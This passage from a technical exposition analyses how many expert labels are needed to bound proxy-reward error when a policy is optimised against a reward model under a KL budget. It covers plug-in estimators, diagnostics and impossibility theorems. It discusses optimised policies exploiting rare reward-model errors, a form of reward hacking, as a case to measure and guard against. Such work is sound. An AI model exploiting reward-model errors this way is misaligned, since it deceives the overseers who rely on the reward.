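For a Gaussian density with mean zero, this gives x* = λσ², which is also the mean of the tilted distribution. The other location is the edge of the sample, x̄, which can be defined as the value that an output's error exceeds with probability 1/n, so that a sample of n outputs contains one larger error on average. As long as x* is below x̄, the sample covers the region that contributes most to the moment-generating function, and the estimate stays close to the true value. As λ increases, x* moves outwards while x̄ stays fixed, and they meet at the critical value λ_c.

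For Gaussian errors and large n, x̄ is approximately σ√(2 log n). Setting λσ² equal to this gives

λ_c = √(2 log n) / σ.

Rohwer and colleagues report the growth rate, √(log n), without the constant. The constant matters for the KL budget, although even the full formula gives values that are somewhat too high at practical sample sizes. With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, it gives 4.3, while the exact value that one output in 10,000 exceeds is 3.7.

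Rohwer and colleagues recommend different error bars in different ranges of λ. The mathematics behind these ranges comes from *Limit theorems for sums of random exponentials* (Ben Arous, Bogachev and Molchanov, 2005), which describes how the sum of exp(λe_i) behaves as n and λ grow together. The paper extends results that Bovier and colleagues obtained for the Gaussian case from a simplified model of disordered magnets.

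For λ up to λ_c/2, M̂(λ) is approximately normal around M(λ), so the usual standard error, √[(M̂(2λ) − M̂(λ)²)/n], is meaningful. Dividing it by M̂(λ) gives the standard error of Λ̂(λ).

Between λ_c/2 and λ_c the estimate still converges, but its fluctuations follow a skewed stable law, a limiting distribution with infinite variance. Most samples give estimates that are somewhat low, and a few give estimates that are much too high. The usual standard error is misleading here because it depends on M̂(2λ), and 2λ exceeds λ_c. In the Gaussian example at λ = 3, the true standard error of M̂(λ) is 90%, but the value computed from a typical sample of 10,000 would be about 17%. Rohwer and colleagues suggest splitting the data into groups, averaging the groups' estimates and using the scatter between them as the error. This makes the scatter visible, but each group's estimate has a larger downward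 bias because the group is smaller than the whole sample.

Beyond λ_c there is no convergence at all. Rohwer and colleagues write that no useful information about the true function can be inferred there.

### Four kinds of tail

How fast λ_c grows with the number of labels depends on the tail of the errors. Rohwer and colleagues tested four distributions.

With 1,000 draws of Gaussian error, the estimate matched the exact parabola up to the critical value λ_c and then became a straight line, as the derivation predicts. More generally, if the density falls like exp(−x^ρ) with ρ above 1, λ_c grows like (log n)^(1−1/ρ). With ρ = 2, quadrupling λ_c requires raising n to the sixteenth power.

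Exponential errors with mean μ have Λ(λ) = −log(1 − μλ), which becomes infinite at λ = 1/μ. The critical value is therefore 1/μ, however many labels are collected. The computed curve continues smoothly past this point, although Λ is infinite there. Ordinary error bars are valid only for λ below 1/(2μ), because M(2λ) is infinite from there on.

For Bernoulli errors, which are either 0 or 1, the estimate was accurate at every λ with only 20 draws. The true Λ(λ) of a bounded error also becomes a straight line for large λ, so linearisation is correct once the sample contains the largest possible value. Rohwer and colleagues therefore put λ_c at infinity. But in their test the value 1 had probability 0.4. If it had a probability of one in 100,000, nine out of ten samples of 10,000 labels would contain only zeros, and the estimate would be zero at every λ. A cap on the error therefore helps much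 less when errors near the cap are rare. This also follows from their formula for densities that taper off towards the cap, in which λ_c grows like √n if the density vanishes linearly there, but only like the cube root of n if it vanishes quadratically.

If the errors follow a power law, M(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, so λ_c is zero. The estimate is finite for any sample, but it keeps rising as the sample grows. Rohwer and colleagues add that if the measuring instrument cuts off large values, the estimate converges to the log-MGF of the cut-off quantity instead. That log-MGF is the correct target for the summariser, whose errors can't exceed 10 points, but convergence may take more labels than anyone will collect.

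### From λ to the KL budget

Developers choose a KL budget, and the budget determines λ. For Gaussian errors the best λ is √(2K)/σ. This stays below λ_c as long as

K ≤ log n,

and below half of λ_c as long as K ≤ (log n)/4. With 1,000 labels, the plug-in estimate can serve budgets up to about 6.9 nats, and ordinary error bars are valid up to 1.7. A million labels raise these figures only to 13.8 and 3.5. Each additional nat of budget requires 2.7 times as many labels if convergence is enough, and 55 times as many if the developers also want valid error bars. At K = 8 that means about 3,000 labels in the first case and 79 trillion in the second.

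The log n limit also applies to errors with non-Gaussian tails. Ben Arous and colleagues state their thresholds in terms of ρ and its conjugate exponent ρ′ = ρ/(ρ − 1). If we rewrite these thresholds using the KL divergence of the tilted distribution, which equals K at the best λ, the estimate stops converging when this divergence reaches log n, for every ρ above 1. The limit for ordinary error bars is log n divided by 2^ρ′, because the sample must also cover the distribution tilted by 2λ, whose divergence is 2^ρ′ times as large. This is a quarter of log n for Gaussian tails and an eighth for ρ = 1.5, and the fraction goes to zero as the tail approaches an exponential. For exponential errors, ordinary error bars are valid only below λ = 1/(2μ), a budget of 1 − log 2, or 0.31 nats. This limit does not depend on n, so no number of labels makes them valid at K = 2.

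Research on importance sampling leads to the same threshold. Importance sampling estimates a mean under a target distribution from draws of another distribution, by giving each draw a weight equal to the ratio of the two probabilities. If the target is the tilted distribution and the draws come from the reference policy, the weight is

w = exp(λe) / M(λ),

and the average weight in the sample is M̂(λ)/M(λ). The plug-in estimate is therefore accurate exactly when the average weight is close to 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that this takes roughly exp(L) draws, where L is the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution, provided that log w varies little around its mean under the target. Fewer draws are not enough and many more are not needed. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives necessary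 sample sizes of the same order from information theory.

Fewer draws fail because, when log n is well below L, the average weight in a typical sample is close to 0 instead of 1. To prove this, we can choose a threshold a that is much larger than n, with log a still well below L. The mean of w under the reference policy is 1, so by Markov's inequality a draw has a weight above a with probability at most 1/a. All n weights are therefore at most a with probability at least 1 − n/a, which is close to 1. Weights up to a contribute to the mean only the probability that the tilted distribution assigns to outputs with such weights, and that probability is small because log a is well below L.

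The margin implied by "well below" is wide. For Gaussian errors, log w has mean K and standard deviation √(2K) under the tilted distribution. At K = 8 the standard deviation is 4, so the range within one standard deviation of the threshold runs from 55 labels to 163,000. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the result by proving that the average weight converges to 1 if and only if w/n goes to zero for a draw from the target. When log w can lie any number of standard deviations above its mean, this requires log n to exceed the KL divergence by much more than one standard deviation. The log n limit is therefore optimistic at any practical sample size.

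### The plug-in bound as a reweighted sample

The log n limit has a simple explanation when one looks at the bound itself. Let q be any set of non-negative weights on the n labelled outputs that add up to 1, and let u be the uniform weights 1/n. The divergence of q from u is

KL(q‖u) = Σ q_i log(n·q_i).

The plug-in bound equals the largest weighted mean Σ q_i·e_i over all q with KL(q‖u) at most K.

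The proof applies the change-of-measure bound to the sample instead of the reference policy. This makes the log-MGF Λ̂(λ), so no weighted mean within the budget can exceed the plug-in bound. As with the reference policy, the tilted weights, proportional to exp(λe_i), attain the bound at the λ where their divergence from uniform equals K. If the errors are not all equal, this divergence increases continuously from zero at λ = 0 towards log(n/m) as λ goes to infinity, where m is the number of outputs that share the largest error (usually one). Such a λ therefore exists whenever K is below log(n/m). If K is at least log(n/m), all the weight can go on the largest error, e_max. The weighted mean is then e_max, which is also the limit of (Λ̂(λ) + K)/λ as λ grows, so the largest weighted mean again equals the plug-in bound.

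*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), a paper on planning under rare hazards, uses a closely related identity. An adversary reweights a finite list of scenarios and incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. The worst case is the logarithm of an average of exponentials over the scenarios.

For any budget K of at least log n, the plug-in bound is thus the largest error in the sample, and increasing K further doesn't change it. But the optimised policy can produce outputs that nobody has labelled, and a large budget lets it produce them often. For example, best-of-N sampling has a divergence of at most about log N − 1, so a budget of log n allows it to choose the highest-scoring of about 2.7n draws, which is more draws than there are labels.

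The table shows the consequences for Gaussian errors with σ = 1 and 10,000 labels. The largest error in such a sample is 3.85 on average.

| KL budget K (nats) | True bound | Typical plug-in bound | Share of M(λ) from errors above 3.85, at the best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3% |
| 4.5 | 3 | 2.9 | 20% |
| 8 | 4 | 3.7 | 56% |
| 18 | 6 | 3.9 | 98% |

At K = 2 the estimate is usable. The 7% standard error of M̂(λ) causes an error of about 0.04 in the bound, and this figure is reliable because λ = 2 is just below half of λ_c. At K = 8, still within the log n limit of 9.2, a typical sample gives a bound 0.3 too low. At K = 18 the plug-in bound is 3.9, while the true bound is 6. Repeating the labelling would not reveal the problem, because the largest error varies by only about 0.3 between samples. The chance that a sample of 10,000 contains an error above 6 is one in 100,000.

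These values come from a case where the true distribution is known. Developers working with expert labels don't know it, so they have to judge from the sample whether λ is too large.

### Diagnostics

The simplest check is the share of the sum that comes from its largest term:

r(λ) = exp(λe_max) / Σ exp(λe_i).

Ragone and Bouchet (2019), in *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models*, used it to study long hot and cold spells over Europe in a simulated climate. They set the critical λ where the largest term reached 50% of the sum, a threshold they call arbitrary, and gave error bars only for the inner half of the resulting range. They warn that without such a check, curves can look well behaved but have converged to the wrong values.

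A 50% threshold is too lenient here. In the Gaussian example, a typical sample of 10,000 reaches it only when λ is about 5 or more, where the plug-in estimate is already more than 1.5 nats too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a much stricter threshold, such as 1%, for the largest term's share of the sum, averaged over repeated samples. In the same example, the largest term's share in a typical sample passes 1% at a λ of about 1.5, which corresponds to a budget of 1.1 nats. The 50% threshold would allow a budget more than ten times as large.

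Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the largest term's share must be small if the estimate is accurate, but a small share does not guarantee accuracy. To restate their counterexample in terms of proxy errors, suppose that one output in a million has an error of 6.9 points and all others have an error of zero. At λ = 2, the exponential of the large error is about a million, so M(λ) is about 2 and half of it comes from that one output. A sample of 10,000 labels misses that output 99% of the time. When it does, the largest term's share is one in 10,000, far below any reasonable threshold, but the estimate of Λ(λ) is 0 instead of 0.69. Chatterjee and Diaconis still expect the check to work in many natural examples, and they prove a version of it for a class of models from statistical physics.

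The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted outputs to which the weighted sample is equivalent. It is usually computed as (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i², which equals n·M̂(λ)²/M̂(2λ). For large n it approaches n divided by M(2λ)/M(λ)². This ratio is one plus the χ²-divergence between the tilted distribution and the reference, the quantity that determines the required sample size in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020). At K = 2 in the Gaussian example, the 10,000 labels are equivalent to 183 equally weighted ones. At K = 8 the true ratio is almost 9 million, so the formula with exact values would give an effective sample size of about 0.001. The version computed from data can never fall below 1, because it uses M̂(2λ), which is far too low in the same samples.

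*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* proposes an alternative effective sample size, n divided by the exponential of KL(q‖u), where q is the normalised weights and u is the uniform distribution over the n samples. At the λ that minimises the plug-in bound, KL(q‖u) equals K whenever K is below log n, so the effective sample size is n·exp(−K) whatever the errors are. It therefore can't be used to detect a bad sample, but it is convenient for planning. With 10,000 labels, the effective sample size is 1,353 at K = 2 and only 3.4 at K = 8.

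Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a small estimated variance is, in principle, not a sound reason to stop labelling. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, depending only on the tolerance, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance, even if the estimate needs far more draws to converge. The sample size in their proof is enormous (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem alone is not a practical concern. However, in their simulation with up to a million draws from a binomial distribution, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and was a misleading guide to the actual error. The share of the largest term correctly indicated that the small samples had not converged.

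A further check uses the tilted mean, the average error under the weights exp(λe_i):

ê(λ) = Σ e_i·exp(λe_i) / Σ exp(λe_i).

The developers divide the labels into groups, compute the tilted mean ê(λ) in each and plot its standard error across groups against λ. The standard error rises steeply between λ_c/2 and λ_c. Well beyond λ_c, each group's tilted mean is its largest error, which doesn't depend on λ, so the curve levels off. Rohwer and colleagues use the maximum of this curve to locate λ_c without knowing the distribution.

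Debiossac, Kiesel and Lutz (2023), in *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit*, tested the method on a glass nanoparticle held by laser light. They measured the work done on the particle and the heat it exchanged over 5 million stretches of its motion, which they divided into 1,000 blocks. For work, the peaks in the standard error matched the theoretically known range almost exactly. Heat had the same mean as work but broader tails, and its range was markedly smaller. They also note that one can compute the estimate at values of λ where the true function does not exist, as with exponential errors.

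A labelling budget allows far fewer groups. If the developers split 1,000 labels into ten groups, the peak shows the critical λ for 100 labels, which for Gaussian errors is about 18% lower than for 1,000, so the check is conservative. But a kind of error that is absent from all 1,000 labels has no effect on the position of the peak.

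## Why samples alone cannot give an upper bound

If a kind of error is absent from the sample, no diagnostic can detect it and no better formula can correct for it. Suppose a rule turns n labels into an upper bound on Λ(λ) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution of errors. Then the bound is almost always infinite. The proof compares two distributions that often produce the same samples.

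### The mixture argument

Let P be the distribution of errors under the reference policy, and fix a positive λ. Define a second distribution, P′, which gives an error of size B with probability p and otherwise a draw from P. It could describe a reference policy that very occasionally writes a summary the reward model overrates enormously. Its moment-generating function is

M′(λ) = (1 − p)·M(λ) + p·exp(λB),

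so its logarithm, Λ′(λ), is at least λB − log(1/p).

A sample of n labels from P′ contains no inserted error with probability (1 − p)^n. In that case, the labels have the same distribution as under P. For p = 1/n, the probability of no inserted error is at least 25% when n ≥ 2 and about 37% when n is large.

Let U be the upper confidence bound. Under P′, U can fall below Λ′(λ) with probability at most δ, and this includes the samples without an inserted error. The probability that U falls below Λ′(λ) under P, multiplied by (1 − p)^n, is therefore at most δ, which gives

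Pr_P[ U ≥ λB − log(1/p) ] ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − p)^n.

This inequality holds for samples from P. Since B can be arbitrarily large, U must be infinite with at least the probability on the right, which rises to 1 − δ as p goes to zero. A 95% upper bound that is valid for every distribution is therefore infinite in at least 95% of samples, even if every proxy error is zero.

For the summariser with Gaussian errors, σ = 0.8 and K = 2, the best λ is 2.5 and M(2.5) is 7.4. If one output in 10,000 instead has an error of 10 points, M(2.5) rises to 7.2 million and Λ(2.5) rises from 2.0 to 15.8. More than a third of samples of 10,000 labels contain none of these outputs. A smaller λ reduces the effect, but the limit on the mean error still rises from 1.6 points to 3.0. The limit rises by the same amount when one output in 10,000 has no label.

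Adding a few standard errors to the plug-in estimate does not give a reliable upper bound. Suppose that one output in 200,000 has an error of 10 points and all others have an error of zero. In 95% of samples of 10,000 labels, every error is zero, so the plug-in estimate, its standard error and the resulting upper limit are all zero, while the true Λ(2.5) is 12.8. An interval with a nominal confidence of 95% therefore contains the true value at most 5% of the time. The plug-in estimate does converge for this distribution, but only with far more labels, and developers can't work out how many without knowing the distribution.

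### The same result for the mean

M(λ) is the mean of exp(λe), and statisticians have long known that means have this problem. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the original theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give a modern version, for values unbounded in both directions, in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If a confidence interval for the mean is valid at level 1 − α for every distribution with a finite mean, then it contains any given number with probability at least 1 − α. Their proof also uses a mixture, in which a sufficiently remote value can move the mean to any chosen number while having so little probability that n samples almost never include it.

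Zero is always a valid lower limit for M(λ) because exp(λe) is never negative, so only the upper half of the theorem carries over. Chen (2023) sets out the one-sided version in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. It shows that if a rule always returns a finite upper limit for even one distribution, that limit is almost never valid for some other distributions. Accepting a lower confidence level, such as 50%, therefore doesn't help.

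The theorem also covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to take another, so developers who keep labelling until the estimate looks stable cannot get an upper bound from samples alone any more than those who fix n in advance. Knowing that M(λ) is finite is not enough either, because inserting one finite error into P leaves M(λ) finite for every λ, and the mixture argument still works. It works even if the developers know that the errors have a maximum but not what it is.

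The exponential makes the problem much worse than it is for an ordinary mean. A value that occurs once in a million draws has to be about a million to raise the mean by 1. An error that occurs equally rarely has to be only log(10⁶)/2.5, or about 5.5 points, to raise M(2.5) by 1. The fluent summary with an invented result has an error of this size.

### The log n ceiling

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a related theorem about KL divergence. Suppose π is known completely, but π0 is known only through n ≥ 2 independent samples. Suppose also that a rule returns a lower bound on KL(π‖π0) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair of distributions. Then for any π0, the rule returns at most log n with probability at least 1 − 4δ, which is 96% when δ = 0.01.

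The proof mixes a little of π into π0:

π̃0 = (1 − 1/n)·π0 + (1/n)·π.

π̃0 gives every output at least 1/n of the probability that π gives it, so the log ratio of π to π̃0 is at most log n, and so is its mean under π, KL(π‖π̃0). A valid rule must therefore return at most log n in at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples from π̃0. At least a quarter of these samples contain no draw from π, and those have the same distribution as samples from π0. If the rule returned more than log n in over a fraction 4δ of samples from π0, it would therefore fail in over a fraction δ of samples from π̃0. So even if the true divergence is 500 nats, a valid rule given 10,000 draws from π0 can return more than 9.2 nats with probability at most 4δ.

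The change-of-measure inequality, KL(π‖π0) ≥ λ·E_π[e] − Λ(λ), carries this result over to the log-MGF. If U were a valid upper bound on Λ(λ), then λ·E_π[e] − U would be a valid lower bound on the divergence, and it could not reliably exceed log n. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, therefore,

U ≥ λ·E_π[e] − log n.

This holds for any choice of π. Choosing a policy that always makes an error of size B gives the mixture result with p = 1/n. McAllester and Stratos begin with this kind of bound and then prove the general theorem, which shows that a different formula for the divergence would not avoid the problem. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates it for the case where both distributions are known only through samples, again with a ceiling of log n.

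The same mixture also covers the case where the developers know a cap B on the error but nothing else about the tail. If an error of size B has probability 1/n, a policy can put all its probability on that error with a KL divergence of log n nats from the reference policy. For any budget K of at least log n, the change-of-measure bound for the mixture is therefore B, and a valid upper limit must also be at least B with probability 1 − 4δ under the original distribution. The plug-in bound at such a budget is only the largest error in the sample, which may be smaller than B.

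These limits are easy to overlook. A published theorem about MINE, a neural-network estimator of mutual information, stated that a moderate number of samples was enough for accurate results. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in its proof, which applied Hoeffding's inequality with the range of a variable instead of the range of the variable's exponential. The summariser's errors go up to 10 points, but at λ = 2.5 the exponential of λ times the error goes up to 72 billion.

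The theorem concerns guarantees, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. With Gaussian errors and 10,000 labels, the plug-in estimate at K = 2 is close to the true value. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator of mutual information that has no guarantee, and report that it works well in experiments. They also leave open the possibility that the ceiling might not apply to bounds for particular families of distributions. For proxy error, such a bound would depend on an assumption about the tail of the error distribution.

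### What clean labels exclude

Labels do limit how often an unseen kind of error can occur. Suppose that before labelling the developers define a kind of error, such as summaries that reverse the article's conclusion, and that it has probability p under the reference policy. A sample of n independent, correctly labelled outputs misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, sets this equal to α and uses log(1 − p) ≈ −p to get

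p ≈ log(1/α)/n.

For α = 0.05 this is 3/n, the "rule of three". If none of 1,000 clean labels shows the error, the developers can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most 3 in 1,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule's use in medicine, where Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended reporting such a limit for complications that had not yet occurred.

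The limit is higher when it has to hold for several kinds of error at once. For k kinds it is log(k/α)/n, or 7.6/n for 100 kinds at 95% confidence. Colombi and colleagues warn against setting k to the number of kinds missing from the sample, because which kinds are missing depends on the sample. If every output belongs to exactly one kind, Painsky has a limit that does not depend on the number of kinds. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, it is about 10/n. But a summary can have several kinds of error, and Colombi and colleagues show that if the list of possible kinds is also infinite, no useful limit that depends only on n is valid. They derive limits from the observed counts instead.

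Errors larger than the largest in the sample need no list. Let t be the error level that a fraction p of the reference policy's outputs exceed. More than a fraction p of outputs can have errors above the largest labelled error only if all n labelled errors fall below t, which again has probability (1 − p)^n for a continuous distribution. So, with 95% confidence, at most a fraction 3/n of the reference policy's outputs have an error larger than the largest in the sample. We cannot tell from the sample how much larger those errors are.

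Labelling mistakes weaken the rule. If labellers recognise the error with probability c, the chance of missing it in n labels is (1 − cp)^n, and the limit becomes 3/(cn). This is about 5/n when c = 0.59, and there is no limit if labellers never recognise the error.

### What an unseen error still permits

Suppose that for every prompt a kind of response with error B has probability p under the reference policy, and that all other responses have a mean error of zero. The cheapest way for a policy to raise this probability to q is to keep the relative proportions within the two groups of responses unchanged. The KL divergence is then that of two distributions with two outcomes each:

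kl(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The largest q within the budget satisfies kl(q, p) = K and gives a mean error of qB. Once K reaches log(1/p), the policy can put all its probability on responses with error B, which makes its mean error B.

After 10,000 clean labels, p can still be 3 in 10,000. At K = 1, this gives q = 0.18, so nearly one response in five could have an error that no expert has seen. For the summariser, with B = 10, the mean error could then be 1.8 points, compared with a Gaussian limit of 1.1. The table gives q for p = 3/n.

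| KL budget K (nats) | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| 1 | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| 2 | 46% | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 78% | 58% | 37% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 68% |

More labels reduce q only slowly, because q depends on the logarithm of p. At K = 2, a thousand times as many labels reduce q from 46% to 20%. The mean error is also proportional to B, so an unseen error three times as large more than cancels this gain. Even an error with a probability of one in 10²⁰, too rare to appear in any practical sample, could make up 5% of the optimised policy's outputs at this budget.

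The KL budget does give some protection against extremely improbable responses if their errors are moderate. Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for short texts that a reward model rates highly. The best text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. Using it for 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. With a budget of K = 2, a policy could use such a text only about 0.15% of the time. If the text's error were 10 points, this would add 0.015 points to the mean error, but if its error could be arbitrarily large, so could the increase in the mean.

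These values of q describe the worst policy within the budget, and real methods can be much more restricted. Best-of-16 sampling makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so it can raise a probability of 3 in 10,000 to at most 0.5%, which adds about 0.05 points when B = 10. The KL divergence of best-of-16 can be as high as 1.8 nats, and a KL budget that large allows q = 30%. Developers who know they will use only best-of-16 should therefore base this bound on the factor of 16 rather than the KL divergence.

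Optimisation also doesn't change which articles the policy is given. If an error is possible only for one article in 5,000, it can't appear in more than one summary in 5,000, however much the policy is optimised. The table applies to errors that are rare responses to ordinary articles. A small sample can miss both kinds of error, but optimisation can make only the rare responses much more common.

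### Why samples can show that Λ(λ) is large

In the other direction, a guarantee needs no assumption about the tail. The plug-in average M̂(λ) is never negative and has mean M(λ), so by Markov's inequality it exceeds M(λ)/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Λ(λ) ≥ Λ̂(λ) − log(1/δ).

Developers subtract 3.0 nats from the plug-in estimate to get a lower bound on Λ(λ) with 95% confidence. Suppose one of 1,000 labelled summaries has an error of 9 points. At λ = 2.5, this summary alone makes the plug-in estimate at least 2.5 × 9 − log 1,000, or 15.6. The true Λ(2.5) is then at least 12.6 with 95% confidence, whereas Gaussian errors with σ = 0.8 would give 2.0.

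The asymmetry arises because exponentials are positive. Unseen outputs can't offset a large sample average with negative exponentials, but they can raise the true mean by any amount when the sample average is small. A sample can therefore show that a proposed limit on proxy error is too low, but a sample without large errors can't show that the limit is high enough. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) draws the same distinction. It develops tests for a mean that require only non-negative values and permit infinite variance, while the classical confidence bounds it discusses need a known range, a known variance or a condition on the tail.

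### Does it matter that a model has finitely many outputs?

One can object that this applies only to unbounded errors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with a limited output length has a largest error on any finite set of prompts.

But an upper bound on Λ(λ) requires a number for the largest error, not just the knowledge that one exists. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) makes this argument for a non-negative variable with finitely many values. If one outcome has probability τ and value v/τ, the mean is at least v, and the data don't limit v until that outcome appears in the sample. To find the largest error directly, the developers would have to examine every possible text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

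Rohwer and colleagues consider a similar objection in physics, that every measuring device has a limited range. They reply that this limit is not fundamental, since a better device could record larger values. They argue that a quantity should count as unbounded if one could always extend the range to include the largest value in any finite sample.

For the summariser, whether the error has a cap depends on what the expert's scale represents. If the developers care about exactly the score from 0 to 10, no error can exceed 10 points. This limits the error inserted in the mixture argument, so a finite upper bound exists. But if the developers care about the harm a summary does, a useless summary and one that gives a fatal dose of a drug may both get 0, although the second is far worse. The 10-point cap then applies only to the recorded error.

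Clipping the reward model's output does not give an upper bound, because it limits how high the proxy reward can be but not how low the true reward can go, and the error depends on both. If the developers measure the true reward by what people would pay to replace one summary with another, its lowest possible value depends on what people would pay to replace the worst summary the model could write. The developers need to know that amount before they can set a cap, and they cannot learn it from a sample of ordinary summaries.

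## Upper confidence bounds under a stated assumption

An upper confidence bound on Λ(λ) needs an assumption about errors absent from the sample. The developers can assume a cap on the error, a bound on a higher moment of exp(λe), or a constant that limits the whole tail. The examples below use the summariser with Gaussian errors (mean zero, σ = 0.8) and K = 2, where the true limit on the mean error is 1.6 points. Confidence is 95% throughout, so log(1/δ) is 3.0.

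### A cap and a variance

Suppose that no error exceeds B, that the mean error is μ, and that the variance is at most v. With b = B − μ, Bennett's inequality states that

M(λ) ≤ exp(λμ) · [ b²/(b² + v) · exp(−λv/b) + v/(b² + v) · exp(λb) ].

The right side is the moment-generating function of an error that takes two values, B with probability v/(b² + v) and μ − v/b otherwise. No distribution with the same cap, mean and variance has a larger M(λ), so a tighter bound would need information beyond these three quantities. For the summariser, with B = 10 and v = 0.64, the worst case is an error of 10 points in one output out of 157 and −0.064 in all others. The resulting limit on the mean error is 5.3 points.

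Gourgoulias and colleagues arrange the bounds for capped errors by tightness. Bennett's bound with a variance is the tightest. If the developers know the mean and both ends of the range, A and B, but not the variance, they can substitute the largest possible variance, (μ − A)(B − μ). For the summariser this is 100, and the worst case becomes a coin toss between −10 and 10. A policy can then put all its probability on 10 for log 2, or 0.69 nats, so at K = 2 the limit is simply the cap. Hoeffding's bound needs only the length of the range and is looser still, with a limit of 20 points. (The closed form that Gourgoulias and colleagues print for it is twice what their own inequality implies. Anyone who copies it gets 40 points, which is valid but even less useful.)

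The developers don't know the variance and have to replace v with an upper confidence bound. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove one for variables between 0 and 1. Rescaled to errors between A and B, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

σ ≤ s + (B − A)·√(2 log(1/δ)/(n − 1)),

where s is the sample standard deviation. With 10,000 labels and s = 0.8, the bound is 1.29 points, and the limit on the mean error rises from 5.3 to 6.4. With 1,000 labels the bound on σ is 2.35. The easiest mistake here is to forget the factor B − A, which is 20 for the summariser. The bound then appears to be 0.82.

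Much of the increase is avoidable. Maurer and Pontil's proof allows for the largest fluctuation the sample variance could have, given the range. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) estimates this fluctuation from the data instead. With its default settings, 10,000 Gaussian errors give a bound of about 0.94 on σ and a limit of 5.6 points. With either method, the developers also need an upper bound on the mean error, and they have to split δ between the two bounds.

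Even with the exact variance, the limit is more than three times the true value. If the two-point distribution were correct, a sample of 10,000 labels would contain about 64 errors of 10 points. If the expert has seen none, that distribution can be ruled out, but the bound from Bennett's inequality doesn't reflect this because it uses only the variance from the sample.

### A cap and the sample of exponentials

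The developers can use more of the sample by treating exp(λe) itself as the variable. It lies between 0 and exp(λB), and M(λ) is its mean, so any confidence bound for the mean of a bounded variable applies. Hoeffding's inequality gives

M(λ) ≤ M̂(λ) + exp(λB)·√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The drawback is the factor exp(λB), which is 72 billion at λ = 2.5. With 10,000 labels, the formula therefore adds 880 million to a plug-in average of about 7.4. A hundred times as many labels would reduce this amount only tenfold.

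Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the average of exp(λe) requires the range of exp(λe), but it is easy to use the range of λe by mistake. McAllester and Stratos found this mistake in the proof in *MINE* (2018). The proof applies the inequality to the average of a function T with values between −c and c, then applies it with the same c to the average of exp(T), which can be as large as exp(c). The theorem's sample size therefore grows roughly like the cube of c, when a correct application makes it grow exponentially.

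For the summariser, T corresponds to λe and c to λB, which is 25. The values of λe span 50 units. If the developers enter this range, the formula adds only 0.6 to the plug-in average, and the limit on the mean error is 1.6 points. That happens to be correct if the errors are Gaussian. But in the earlier example, where one output in 10,000 has an error of 10 points, the true limit is 3.0, and a sample without that error would still give 1.6.

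Other papers have relied on the faulty theorem. *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) uses it to calculate that a network with 10,000 parameters needs 18,756,256 samples for an accuracy of 0.1. That calculation uses c = 1, where exp(c) is only 2.7, so the mistake matters far less than at c = 25. *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization* (2020) adapts the proof to its own estimator, including the step with the wrong range.

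Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for exp(λe) because it allows for a variable that is often near the top of its range. Most values of exp(λe) are a tiny fraction of exp(λB). An empirical Bernstein bound takes advantage of this by using the sample variance. In Maurer and Pontil's version,

M(λ) ≤ M̂(λ) + √(2V̂·log(2/δ)/n) + exp(λB)·7 log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V̂ is the sample variance of exp(λe). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains the construction as a high-probability upper bound on the variance placed inside Bernstein's inequality. Each of the two steps uses half of δ, hence log(2/δ). The cap now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. That term is indispensable, because the rest of the formula is only the plug-in average plus a few standard errors.

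Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain tighter bounds from an imaginary game. First divide every exponential by exp(λB), so that X_i = exp(λ(e_i − B)) lies between 0 and 1. For each candidate value m of the mean, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true mean is lower. Each label multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + s·(m − X_i),

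where the stake s is between 0 and 1/(1 − m). If the mean really is m, the expected multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game ever reaches 1/δ units with probability at most δ. The developers can therefore rule out every m against which the gambler has reached 1/δ. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this construction, with particular rules for the stakes.

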